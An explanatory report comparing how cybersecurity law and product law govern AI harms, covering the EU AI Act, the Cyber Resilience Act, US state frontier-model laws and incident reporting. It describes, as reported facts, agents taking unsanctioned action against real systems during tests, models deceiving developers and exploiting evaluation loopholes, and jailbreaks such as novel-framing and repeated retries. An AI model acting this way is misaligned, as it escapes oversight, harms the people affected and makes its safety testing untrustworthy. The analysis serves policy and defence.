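# Governing AI safety under cybersecurity law or under product law: what changes

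## What are cybersecurity law and product law, and which of them covers AI today?

Governments trying to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) draw mostly on two older bodies of law. Cybersecurity law protects computer systems and data against unauthorised access, alteration and disruption. Product law determines what companies may sell and who is liable for the harm their goods cause. Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and China have extended one or both to AI, and the choice affects whom regulators oversee, what companies must report and whether an injured person can sue.

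Cybersecurity law and product law overlap. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) is a product law about security. From December 2027, manufacturers may not sell software or connected devices in the EU unless those products meet a standard of protection against attack, much as toy makers may not sell toys with too much lead in the paint. The two bodies of law differ more in the question a lawyer starts with than in their subject matter.

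### The same event under both laws

In April 2025 a gunman at Florida State University killed two people and injured several others. The widow of one of the dead is suing OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. According to The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation*, she alleges that the gunman planned the attack with ChatGPT, and that it told him how to operate a weapon, when the cafeteria was busiest and how many victims it would take to attract national media attention. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT provided only publicly available information.

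Product law concerns whether a maker sold something unsafe. A widow's lawsuit against OpenAI uses this approach. According to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*, the claims include negligence, defective design and failure to warn, and they treat ChatGPT more as a consumer product with safety defects than as a passive online platform.

A security lawyer would ask whether the gunman got past a barrier, for example by using a stolen password, breaking into OpenAI's servers, or tricking the model out of a refusal. None of the claims listed above depends on a break-in. If a customer with an ordinary account types ordinary questions and gets answers, nobody has entered a system without permission, so most cybersecurity law does not apply. It might apply if the chatbot refused and the user reworded the request to get around the refusal, but it is far from obvious that a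 refusal legally counts as a barrier.

Florida's Attorney General has also acted against an AI maker, opening a criminal investigation of OpenAI and suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The attorney Rinkerman (2026) describes the lawsuit as the first of its kind by a US state.

Some cases fit neither cybersecurity law nor product law well. On 25 July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make and deploy biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) raises the question of whether the company should have notified law enforcement about those users. That would be a duty to report customers, whereas breach-reporting rules deal with intrusions and product rules deal with the goods.

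### What cybersecurity law protects

Security engineers protect confidentiality (only people with permission can read something), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it works when its users need it). An AI company needs all three because it holds private conversations, a saboteur could tamper with its training data, and a flood of fake traffic could take down its service. Its most valuable secret is often the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who copies a chatbot's weights onto their own machines can run the chatbot without an account and without the company watching.

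None of these headings covers harmful content. A chatbot that explains poisons to anyone who asks can still keep its data confidential, run exactly as its developer left it and stay online.

Lawmakers protect computer systems with three kinds of rule, one of which is the anti-hacking statute, which punishes the intruder. The main one in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing that section against anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer. It also mentions people who use AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks on their own, to access data unlawfully. Both provisions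 assume that a person is using the AI to commit the offence.

Other rules oblige organisations to secure what they run or sell. The EU's NIS2 Directive places this duty on operators in critical sectors such as energy and health, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) places it on manufacturers. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a guide from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, the CRA covers any hardware or software that connects directly or indirectly to a network, from laptops and mobile apps to industrial sensors. Manufacturers must design these products securely and handle vulnerabilities, or weaknesses an attacker can use, for as long as the products are in operation.

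Reporting duties make up the rest. The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but the duty to report depends on a rule that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has yet to bring into effect. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline, and the final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still under review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA, though others may do so voluntarily. Mascellino adds that CISA's new form requires organisations to specify the kind of attack, such as malicious software, deception of staff or insider action. A company whose chatbot gave a customer a dangerous answer without anyone breaking in would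 struggle to complete it.

### The two halves of product law

Product safety regulation works through public authorities. Before the first sale, the manufacturer must carry out a conformity assessment, showing, alone or with an outside body, that the product meets the legal requirements. After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor how the product performs. In the EU, a market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products on sale, can order a correction, withdrawal or recall.

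*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) describes when an authority could recall an AI system under the draft of the EU's AI Act. A recall was possible if the risk to health, safety or fundamental rights went beyond what is acceptable for the system's intended purpose, or under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. The test doesn't require that anyone has attacked the system, and a maker must therefore consider how customers will predictably use it, including in ways the instructions forbid.

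Courts apply product liability law after someone has been harmed. Two kinds of claim matter most for AI, and the Florida suit makes both. In a design defect claim, the injured person argues that the design makes every unit of the product unsafe, as with a car whose fuel tank ruptures in minor collisions. In a failure-to-warn claim, the injured person argues that the maker knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell buyers, as with a drug whose leaflet omits a serious side effect.

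It used to be unclear whether software counted as a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles this for member states by explicitly including software, and it covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a manufacturer owes compensation for harm caused by a defect even if the injured person cannot prove negligence. An analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that AI often behaves more like a service, because its results vary with the data, the setting and the skill of the people who deploy it. Liability for services usually depends on proof of negligence. The IAPP's argument is strongest when a hospital or a bank adapts someone else's model. It is weaker for a chatbot that one company trains, hosts and sells under its own name, since hardly anyone else affects how it performs.

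### Jailbreaks, model theft and misaligned behaviour

AI can fail in many ways, and three of them show most clearly where the two bodies of law come apart.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. For example, a chatbot might refuse to give a user a poison recipe, but provide it when the user presents the request as dialogue for a novel. The user does this using only the text box that every customer has.

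Model theft means taking a model's weights without permission, as when an employee copies the weight files to a private drive and sells them to a competitor. The term doesn't cover distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by asking it a very large number of questions and training another model on the replies.

Misaligned behaviour is action by a model that neither its developer nor its user intended or wanted, and that no outside attacker caused. An everyday example would be an agent that is told to free up disk space and deletes the company's backups. More serious cases have occurred. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, and two leading developers each published accounts of agents that took unsanctioned action against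 real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

### Safety, security and how AI mixes them

Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents, such as those caused by a worn brake or a tired operator, and "security" for protection against attackers, who deliberately look for weak points. Some languages use one word for both (German *Sicherheit*, Chinese *anquan*), but the distinction is useful in practice. A manufacturer can test a thousand brakes and estimate how often one will fail. An average failure rate is of little use against an attacker, who finds the one case in a million where a lock gives way and then repeats it.

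Product law deals roughly with accidents, and cybersecurity law with attackers. AI blurs this division in several places. For example, someone who jailbreaks a chatbot is both a customer and an attacker, and the training that makes the model refuse is both a safety feature of the product and the only defense against the attack. If that training fails, calling the failure a product defect is about as accurate as calling it a security breach.

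Problems with data can also be hard to classify as accidents or attacks. Kretschmer and colleagues note that the data behind a model can go stale because the world changes, which researchers call concept drift. People can also alter data deliberately to steer a model's results, either with tricks like those that websites use to climb search rankings or with outright attacks. In both cases, the maker may see much the same decline in the model's answers, and retraining may help. A regulator who must first establish whether the cause was an accident or an attack could wait months for an answer that isn't needed to fix the model. The AI Act addresses both concerns in a single article, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" from high-risk systems.

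Misaligned behaviour is the hardest to classify. An AI agent that breaks into a server acts as an intruder would, but there may be no human who intended the break-in. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covers such cases without requiring a human intruder. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the Act's catastrophic risks include conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would amount to a cyberattack, theft or murder if a human had committed it. The wording comes from criminal law, but the duties fall on the developer, as they would under product law.

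### The EU's AI Act as product regulation

The AI Act is the most extensive AI statute now in force, and it is designed as a product safety law. Kretschmer and colleagues trace its tools to conventional product safety, liability and cybersecurity law, and describe its aim as making AI "safe and secure like every other hardware or software". The Act sorts AI systems by risk and bans a few practices outright. High-risk systems must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and their providers must manage risks throughout the system's life. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to transparency duties, and the rest face few obligations.

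High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, that already had their own safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. The second covers stand-alone systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, education, border control and access to essential services.

None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and those for AI in products a year later, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both when it came into force on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety legislation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026; Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The European Commission had wanted the start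 to depend on technical standards being ready, but Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates. The regulation did not change the Act's general application date in August 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026).

The new text uses the vocabulary of manufactured goods. Cuatrecasas explains that a provider who lawfully put at least one unit of a "type and model" of high-risk system on the market before the deadline may keep supplying units without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. A significant design change triggers the full obligations. This rule is easy to apply to lifts or toys, but a company that adjusts its AI model every few weeks will find it much harder to tell which adjustment changed the design significantly.

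Kretschmer and colleagues argue more broadly that product safety regulation, which works backward from a known harm to a measure that prevents it, is a poor fit for a technology with countless uses. The draft Act required data sets to be "free of errors and complete", which they called incompatible with the statistics behind machine learning. The final Act softened this to "the best extent possible". They also doubted that human overseers could check enough of a system's output, or react fast enough, to prevent harm. They proposed relying more on liability, to give firms a reason to know what data went into a system and how to retrain it after a breach of law. Their criticism about countless uses still applies, especially to general-purpose chatbots, which have no single intended purpose to be tested against.

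The EU's legislators responded to that problem with a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers whose models pose systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering. The Act covers chatbots like ChatGPT mainly through these duties, because answering general questions is not on its list of high-risk uses. The duties do not include the conformity assessment typical of product law, and protecting models against theft and tampering is a cybersecurity duty.

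Two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, show how product law can deal with misuse. They cover AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if it built the system for that purpose. According to Cuatrecasas, it also breaks the law if the system's design or training makes such output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has not taken adequate technical measures to prevent it. A company that deploys someone else's system is liable only if it uses the system specifically to make the material. The provider is therefore partly responsible for a stranger's misuse, and nobody has to show that the stranger defeated a security barrier.

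### The main instruments in December 2026

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act. Executive Order 14409 treats advanced AI mainly as a security matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as treating AI as a strategic asset and "an emerging attack vector". Under the order, the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government early access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

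Two states have gone further, with laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California and New York both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53, which followed the governor's 2024 veto of a stricter bill, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that the law also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature's *SB 53* also lets members of the public report incidents there. In New York, the reports will go to the Department of Financial Services, which, like California's office, is neither a cybersecurity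 agency nor a product regulator.

The state laws also mix cybersecurity and product law in their content. According to Davis Polk, the "critical safety incidents" in the RAISE Act include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model's deception of its own developer, and California's reporting criteria are the same. Jailbreaks are not named, but one would count if it led to a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or a billion dollars in damage. A shooting like the one in Florida falls far below that threshold.

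| Instrument | Type | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the changes of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 | Product regulation, plus separate duties for general-purpose models | Providers and deployers of AI systems; developers of general-purpose models | In general application since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) | Product regulation about security | Manufacturers, importers and distributors of connected hardware and software | In force since 10 December 2024; reporting duties since 11 September 2026; full duties from 11 December 2027 |
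| EU NIS2 Directive | Cybersecurity law: duties to secure and report | Mostly medium and large organisations in critical sectors, through national laws | In force since January 2023; national laws were due by 17 October 2024 |
| EU revised Product Liability Directive | Product liability | Manufacturers, including software developers, and importers | National laws due by 9 December 2026; covers products that reach the market after that date |
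| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) | Cybersecurity law: anti-hacking crime | Anyone who accesses a computer without authorisation | In force since 1986 |
| US CIRCIA | Cybersecurity law: duty to report | Critical infrastructure organisations | Law since 2022; final rule still under White House review on 10 November 2026 |
| California SB 53 | AI transparency law with elements of both | Developers of frontier models | In force since 1 January 2026 |
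| New York RAISE Act | AI transparency law with elements of both | Developers of frontier models that operate in New York | Final version signed on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Cybersecurity policy | Federal agencies; voluntary for developers | In force since 2 June 2026 |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | Cybersecurity law | Network operators in China | In force since 1 June 2017; amendments that added a provision on AI took effect on 1 January 2026 |

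Of these instruments, only the AI Act and SB 53 were written for AI and already bind the companies that develop it. The others cover AI because it is software on a computer, are voluntary for developers, or have not taken effect yet.

Most other countries have even less law specific to AI models. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions are legally binding. None except the EU requires developers to evaluate their models. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates that predate general-purpose AI. In much of the world, whether an AI failure is treated as a security matter or a product matter may therefore depend on which office already existed to handle it.

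## Whom does each body of law expect the harm to come from?

Product law deals mostly with accidents and cybersecurity law with attackers, so their regulators measure risk differently and accept different evidence that a system is safe. A chatbot company that satisfies a product regulator may therefore have little evidence that a security agency would accept.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

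Under the AI Act, a provider starts from its system's intended purpose, which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is any use outside that purpose "which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. If a company sells software for ranking applicants for warehouse jobs, a recruiter who uses it to choose managers is misusing it. The misuse is foreseeable because a recruiter who has already paid for the software will be tempted to use it for other jobs.

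The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It prescribes no formula, but engineers often multiply the two. A 1 in 1,000 chance of €10,000 in damage then counts the same as a 1 in a million chance of €10 million, because the expected loss is €10 in both cases.

For high-risk systems, the European Commission's *Article 9* sets out a procedure based on these definitions. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of the intended use, then estimates their size under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. After the system goes on sale, the provider adds any risks that appear in the data from customers. It must reduce these risks to an acceptable level by changing the design where technically feasible, adding controls for risks that design cannot remove, and informing or training the organisations that use the system. It does not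 have to address risks that neither design nor technical information could reasonably reduce.

The definition of foreseeable misuse does not exclude malicious users. Every chatbot company knows that some people will try to jailbreak its product, so a lawyer could well argue that jailbreaking is foreseeable human behaviour. But the provider also has to estimate the probability of misuse, which is difficult when users are malicious. A company can watch a few hundred recruiters and count how many misuse its ranking software, but people trying to defeat a safeguard change their behaviour when the safeguard changes.

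For general-purpose models, which lack a single intended purpose, the Act starts from systemic risk. The European Commission defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Foreseeability remains part of the test, but developers have to assess the model's capabilities instead of its intended purpose.

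### The Hand test

American courts also consider the probability and severity of harm when they decide whether someone was negligent, along with the burden of taking precautions. The best-known version of this test comes from a dispute about a barge, the *Anna C*. In January 1944 it broke loose from a pier in New York, loaded with flour, drifted into a tanker and sank after the tanker's propeller made a hole in its hull. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had left the evening before.

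Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Suppose an extra filter would cost a chatbot company $2 million a year and prevent a $500 million harm that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected harm, P × L, is $5 million a year, which is more than the filter costs, so under Hand's formula a company that leaves it out is negligent. In the barge case, Hand reasoned without figures, from the short January days, the crowded wartime harbour and the "inevitable haste and bustle" of the work. He held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during the working hours of daylight.

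All of these are sources of accident. Hand's survey of earlier cases did include something like an attack. Boys in Brooklyn had maliciously cast a boat loose from its moorings, and the court excused the owner for having no watchman. Hand set that case aside in one sentence as having no bearing on the *Anna C*.

The formula still works when the danger is an attacker, but P becomes much harder to estimate. Theft, unlike a storm, becomes more likely when the cargo is valuable. P can also depend on how attackers respond to the precaution. If a filter blocks one method of attack and the attackers switch to another, the filter reduces P by less than the company would estimate from its past records.

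Negligence law also requires that the harm was foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, considers a home-control agent that switches on an electric stove while the resident is asleep and starts a fire. The injured person will say broadly that an agent that controls a stove may cause a fire, while the developer will describe the exact chain of events, which nobody had imagined. Judges could accept different descriptions and reach opposite results on the same facts.

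Abungu proposes that when courts decide whether a developer owed a duty of care, they treat physical injury from an autonomous agent's misalignment, malfunction or misuse as foreseeable in general. They would save the detailed inquiry for deciding whether the developer was careless and whether that carelessness caused the injury. Abungu argues that developers choose performance over predictability, so they should not escape liability because their agents are unpredictable. If courts adopted the proposal, a developer could no longer argue that it owed no duty because nobody could have foreseen a malicious user. Courts would still have to decide how much protection against that user was reasonable, which is the question the Hand test helps least with.

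### How security engineers describe an attacker

An attacker looks for the weakest point. If a chatbot reliably refuses dangerous requests in English and French but often fails to in Welsh, its average refusal rate may look excellent because few people write to it in Welsh, but an attacker will use Welsh. An attacker who fails can also try again, usually with little effort, and one who succeeds can publish the method so that unskilled people can use it.

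Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) hold in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that nobody can guarantee full protection, because attackers adapt to each new defence. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, a statement of what they must protect, who might attack it, and what resources and access the attackers have.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 for general-purpose AI, shows how to write one. Companies that sign the Code promise to protect their most capable models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. They must state which attackers their defences are meant to stop. One group that every signatory has to include is "non-state external threats", which the glossary defines by four features:

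- **Skill:** roughly that of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- **Time and money:** several months, and up to EUR 1 million for the operation.
- **Equipment:** major cyberattack infrastructure that the group already has.
- **Access:** none to the target organisation at the start.

A description this specific lets a company test its defences. The company could hire ten professional hackers, give them several months and a million euros, and see whether they reach the model weights. The description excludes other attackers, such as a bribed employee or an intelligence service with a hundred times the budget. But signatories must also plan for insiders, which under the Code include AI models themselves, and for any other attackers they expect, given what their models can do.

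The definition measures attackers by their number of people and their budget in euros, so it can go out of date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyberattacks. If such tools let three people do the work of ten, an attack as strong as the Code describes will cost much less than a million euros, and more groups will be able to afford it.

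The Code uses the term "risk modelling" rather than "threat modelling" for the harms a model might cause in use. According to its glossary, "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Risk modelling covers any pathway to a large-scale harm, whether or not an attacker is involved.

### One failure in a thousand

It matters a lot whether a regulator has accidents or attackers in mind. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot's safeguard against dangerous requests fails on 1 input in 1,000. An ordinary user who asks one risky question has a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful answer.

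An attacker keeps asking. The safeguard holds on any single try with probability 0.999. If the tries are independent, it holds on all of n tries with probability 0.999^n, so the attacker's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.999^n

| Number of tries | Safeguard fails on 1 input in 1,000 | Safeguard fails on 1 input in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
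| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

After 1,000 tries the attacker has probably succeeded, and after 5,000 success is nearly certain. Making the safeguard ten times better helps, but an attacker who makes ten times as many tries has about the same chance of success as before. To limit an attacker with 5,000 tries to a 1% chance of success, the developer would need a safeguard that fails only about once in 500,000 tries.

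A product regulator could calculate that, with the same safeguard, if a million customers each ask one risky question, about a thousand will get a harmful answer. Most of those customers will have asked out of curiosity or by accident and will do nothing with the answer, so the expected harm could be small enough to accept. A security engineer would worry about the one person who wants the answer badly enough to ask 5,000 times.

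The calculation assumes that every try has the same 0.1% chance of success, regardless of earlier tries, but real tries are seldom independent. Suppose all the safeguard's failures involve requests in one language. An attacker who never uses that language will fail on all 5,000 tries, while one who starts with it may succeed at once. A thousand rewordings of the same request can amount to far fewer than a thousand separate tries, because the safeguard may catch them all for the same reason. The company may also notice the attempts. If it closes an account after 50 refused requests, the attacker's chance of success on that account is below 5%.

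Attackers may also do better than the formula suggests. They can learn from each refusal which words triggered it, use a program to search for inputs that work, or copy a published method, which may work on the first try. The failure rate may not apply to them either, since the developer probably measured it on ordinary requests, which attackers don't send. The formula is therefore best read as an illustration of how quickly a small failure rate stops protecting against repeated attempts, not as a forecast for a particular chatbot.

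### What counts as proof of safety

Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. If the threshold were one failure in 500 inputs, the hypothetical chatbot safeguard would pass comfortably. That result is sensible for ordinary users if the test inputs resemble what they will type.

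That condition is easier to meet for some AI systems than for others. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) explains that a system built to predict one thing, such as whether a borrower will repay, is comparatively easy to evaluate. The evaluator knows what counts as a right answer, can define the range of inputs, and can expect others to get the same result from the same test. Evaluators of generative models, which produce text or images, have no such right answer to check against. They test general abilities such as reasoning instead, and often learn little from the results about how the model will perform in a particular job.

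It is harder still to show by sampling that a safeguard will withstand attackers. If a safeguard handles n randomly chosen test inputs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a rate below 1 in 500,000, a developer would need about 1.5 million tests in a row without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only for the kinds of inputs tested, and an attacker will look for other kinds.

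Security engineers rely more on attack testing, in which skilled testers try to break the system, the developer fixes the flaws they find, and the testers try again. This shows how much effort an attack takes. For example, a competent team with full access might need six weeks to get past the safeguard. A regulator cannot easily convert that into a probability of harm, but it helps predict which attackers will get through.

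The results of attack tests also go out of date, which product law is not well designed to handle. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which European Commission definitions describe as an unplanned change to the AI system after it has gone on the market. A newly published attack method makes the system less safe without changing the system itself.

But the contrast between one certificate and continuous testing can be overstated. Article 9 requires risk management throughout a system's life. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, companies update their safety report on their most capable models at least every six months. A company may skip that update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, which is how a product regulator would reason. But it must update the report whenever it has reason to think its case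 for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident with a similar model.

Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This has made testing less reliable with both average and hostile inputs, so developers may miss a dangerous capability before release.

### Resistance to attack in the AI Act

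The EU AI Act also obliges providers to plan for attackers. Article 15 treats accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may require backup systems. They must also withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The attacks it names include data poisoning, which is tampering with the training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Nolte and colleagues read the Act's "robustness" as covering unintentional causes and its "cybersecurity" deliberate ones.

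Article 15 requires protection appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider need not stop every attacker. It does not apply until December 2027. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is hard to apply to chatbots, since a person who jailbreaks one is usually a customer with a valid account.

The separate duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk already apply. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers to conduct and document adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and to secure both the model and its physical infrastructure. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, a passage from the Act's preamble, model evaluation is particularly important before a model first goes on the market.

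The Code of Practice makes these duties more specific. Safeguards must be robust enough against jailbreaks and against fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals. The company's testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people likely to misuse it. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin in case someone gets around its safeguards. The European Commission text suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, far less time than attackers will have once the model is on sale.

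Even here, the final decision follows the logic of product law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies estimate the probability and severity of each risk and compare the result with limits set in advance. Companies choose these limits themselves. A company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with Article 55 by other adequate means.

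### Harms without an attacker

Many of the harms that AI causes involve no attacker. Suppose a hiring system recommends 12% of male applicants for interview and 10% of equally qualified women. Each decision may look reasonable, so an attack tester would have no single bad answer to find. A medical chatbot can tell a patient the wrong dose in response to an honest question. A student can come to depend on a writing assistant that works exactly as its maker intended. Critics of the security approach say it draws money and attention away from such cases.

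The EU's rules offer some support for this. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 55 requires cybersecurity for general-purpose models but, unlike Article 15, does not require robustness against unintentional faults. The European Commission's Code requires companies to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discriminatory bias and unreliable performance appear only on a longer list of possible sources of risk.

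The evidence from the *International AI Safety Report* is more mixed. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. But they kept chapters on unreliable models and on threats to human autonomy, so the narrower scope reflects a preference for new risks more than for risks with an attacker.

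Defenders of the security approach can reply that cybersecurity has always covered accidents as well as attacks. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 also covers unintentional causes. A hospital whose records are offline needs them back whether a criminal or a faulty update is to blame. Attack testing can also uncover ordinary mistakes. For example, a tester who searches for the worst possible answer about medicines may find an incorrect dose before a patient sees it.

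This reply works for outages and for rare, dangerous errors. It is much weaker for bias and dependence, where nobody has stolen or altered any data and the service is running normally. To find the gap between 12% and 10%, an investigator has to compare thousands of routine decisions and rely on the averages that security engineers have good reason to distrust.

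## What must be reported after an incident, to whom and how fast?

Regulators can rarely see inside a company's systems, so they depend on the company to report incidents. Under cybersecurity law, the first report is usually due within one to three days, because other organisations may be facing the same attacker and can still protect themselves. Product law often allows up to two weeks, because the regulator wants to find out whether a product repeatedly harms people, which a single report seldom shows.

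An attacker who breaks into one hospital's network may try another the same night. An infusion pump that occasionally delivers the wrong dose causes harm more slowly. Each hospital may see one case a year and blame a nurse, so only an authority that collects reports from hundreds of hospitals will notice that the pump is at fault.

In the EU, security reports go mainly to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps organisations deal with attacks, and often also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Reports about general-purpose AI models go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The table compares the main EU and US rules.

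| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Protection for the company that reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), Article 14 | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | CSIRT and ENISA | Usually not public | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |
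| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | A significant incident at an operator in a critical sector | 24 hours, then 72 hours, then a final report | CSIRT or another national authority | Authorities may inform the public | Reporting does not in itself increase liability |
| US CIRCIA (duties not yet in effect) | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Agencies may not use the report as evidence in enforcement |
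| US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | None; sharing is voluntary | None | Federal agencies or other companies | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests | Shield against lawsuits over the sharing |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Market surveillance authority | Authorities must protect confidential information | None in the article |
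| EU Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Same rules as the AI Act | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing |
| California SB 53 | One of four "critical safety incidents" | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | Exempt from public records requests | None for the company; employees have whistleblower protection |

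From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incidents to be reported to the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted an incident reporting requirement for frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Reports as warnings

The CRA's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026 to connected products regardless of release date, including, for example, a phone app from 2019. According to *Get Ready*, by Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, an incident is severe if it harms the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or lets malicious code into the product. Makers must report a vulnerability only once an attacker is using it.

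A manufacturer can meet a 24-hour deadline because the first form requires little information. The manufacturer must identify itself and the product and, if known, list the countries where the product is sold. For an incident, it must also state whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act. At 72 hours it adds the general nature of the problem, the steps it has taken and what users can do. It may leave the severity, the root cause and the attacker's identity for the final report. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, that report is due within a month for a severe incident, or within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability.

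The CSIRT must pass the notification on without delay to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is on sale. It may hold the notification back in exceptional circumstances on cybersecurity grounds, for example if a leaked description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The manufacturer must also tell affected users how to protect themselves. Werry and colleagues point out that the reporting rules do not oblige the manufacturer to repair the flaw. The duty to repair flaws starts in December 2027.

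NIS2 sets the same 24-hour and 72-hour reporting deadlines for operators in critical sectors, including cloud computing. A company that runs a cloud service and also sells an app may have to report the same break-in under both laws.

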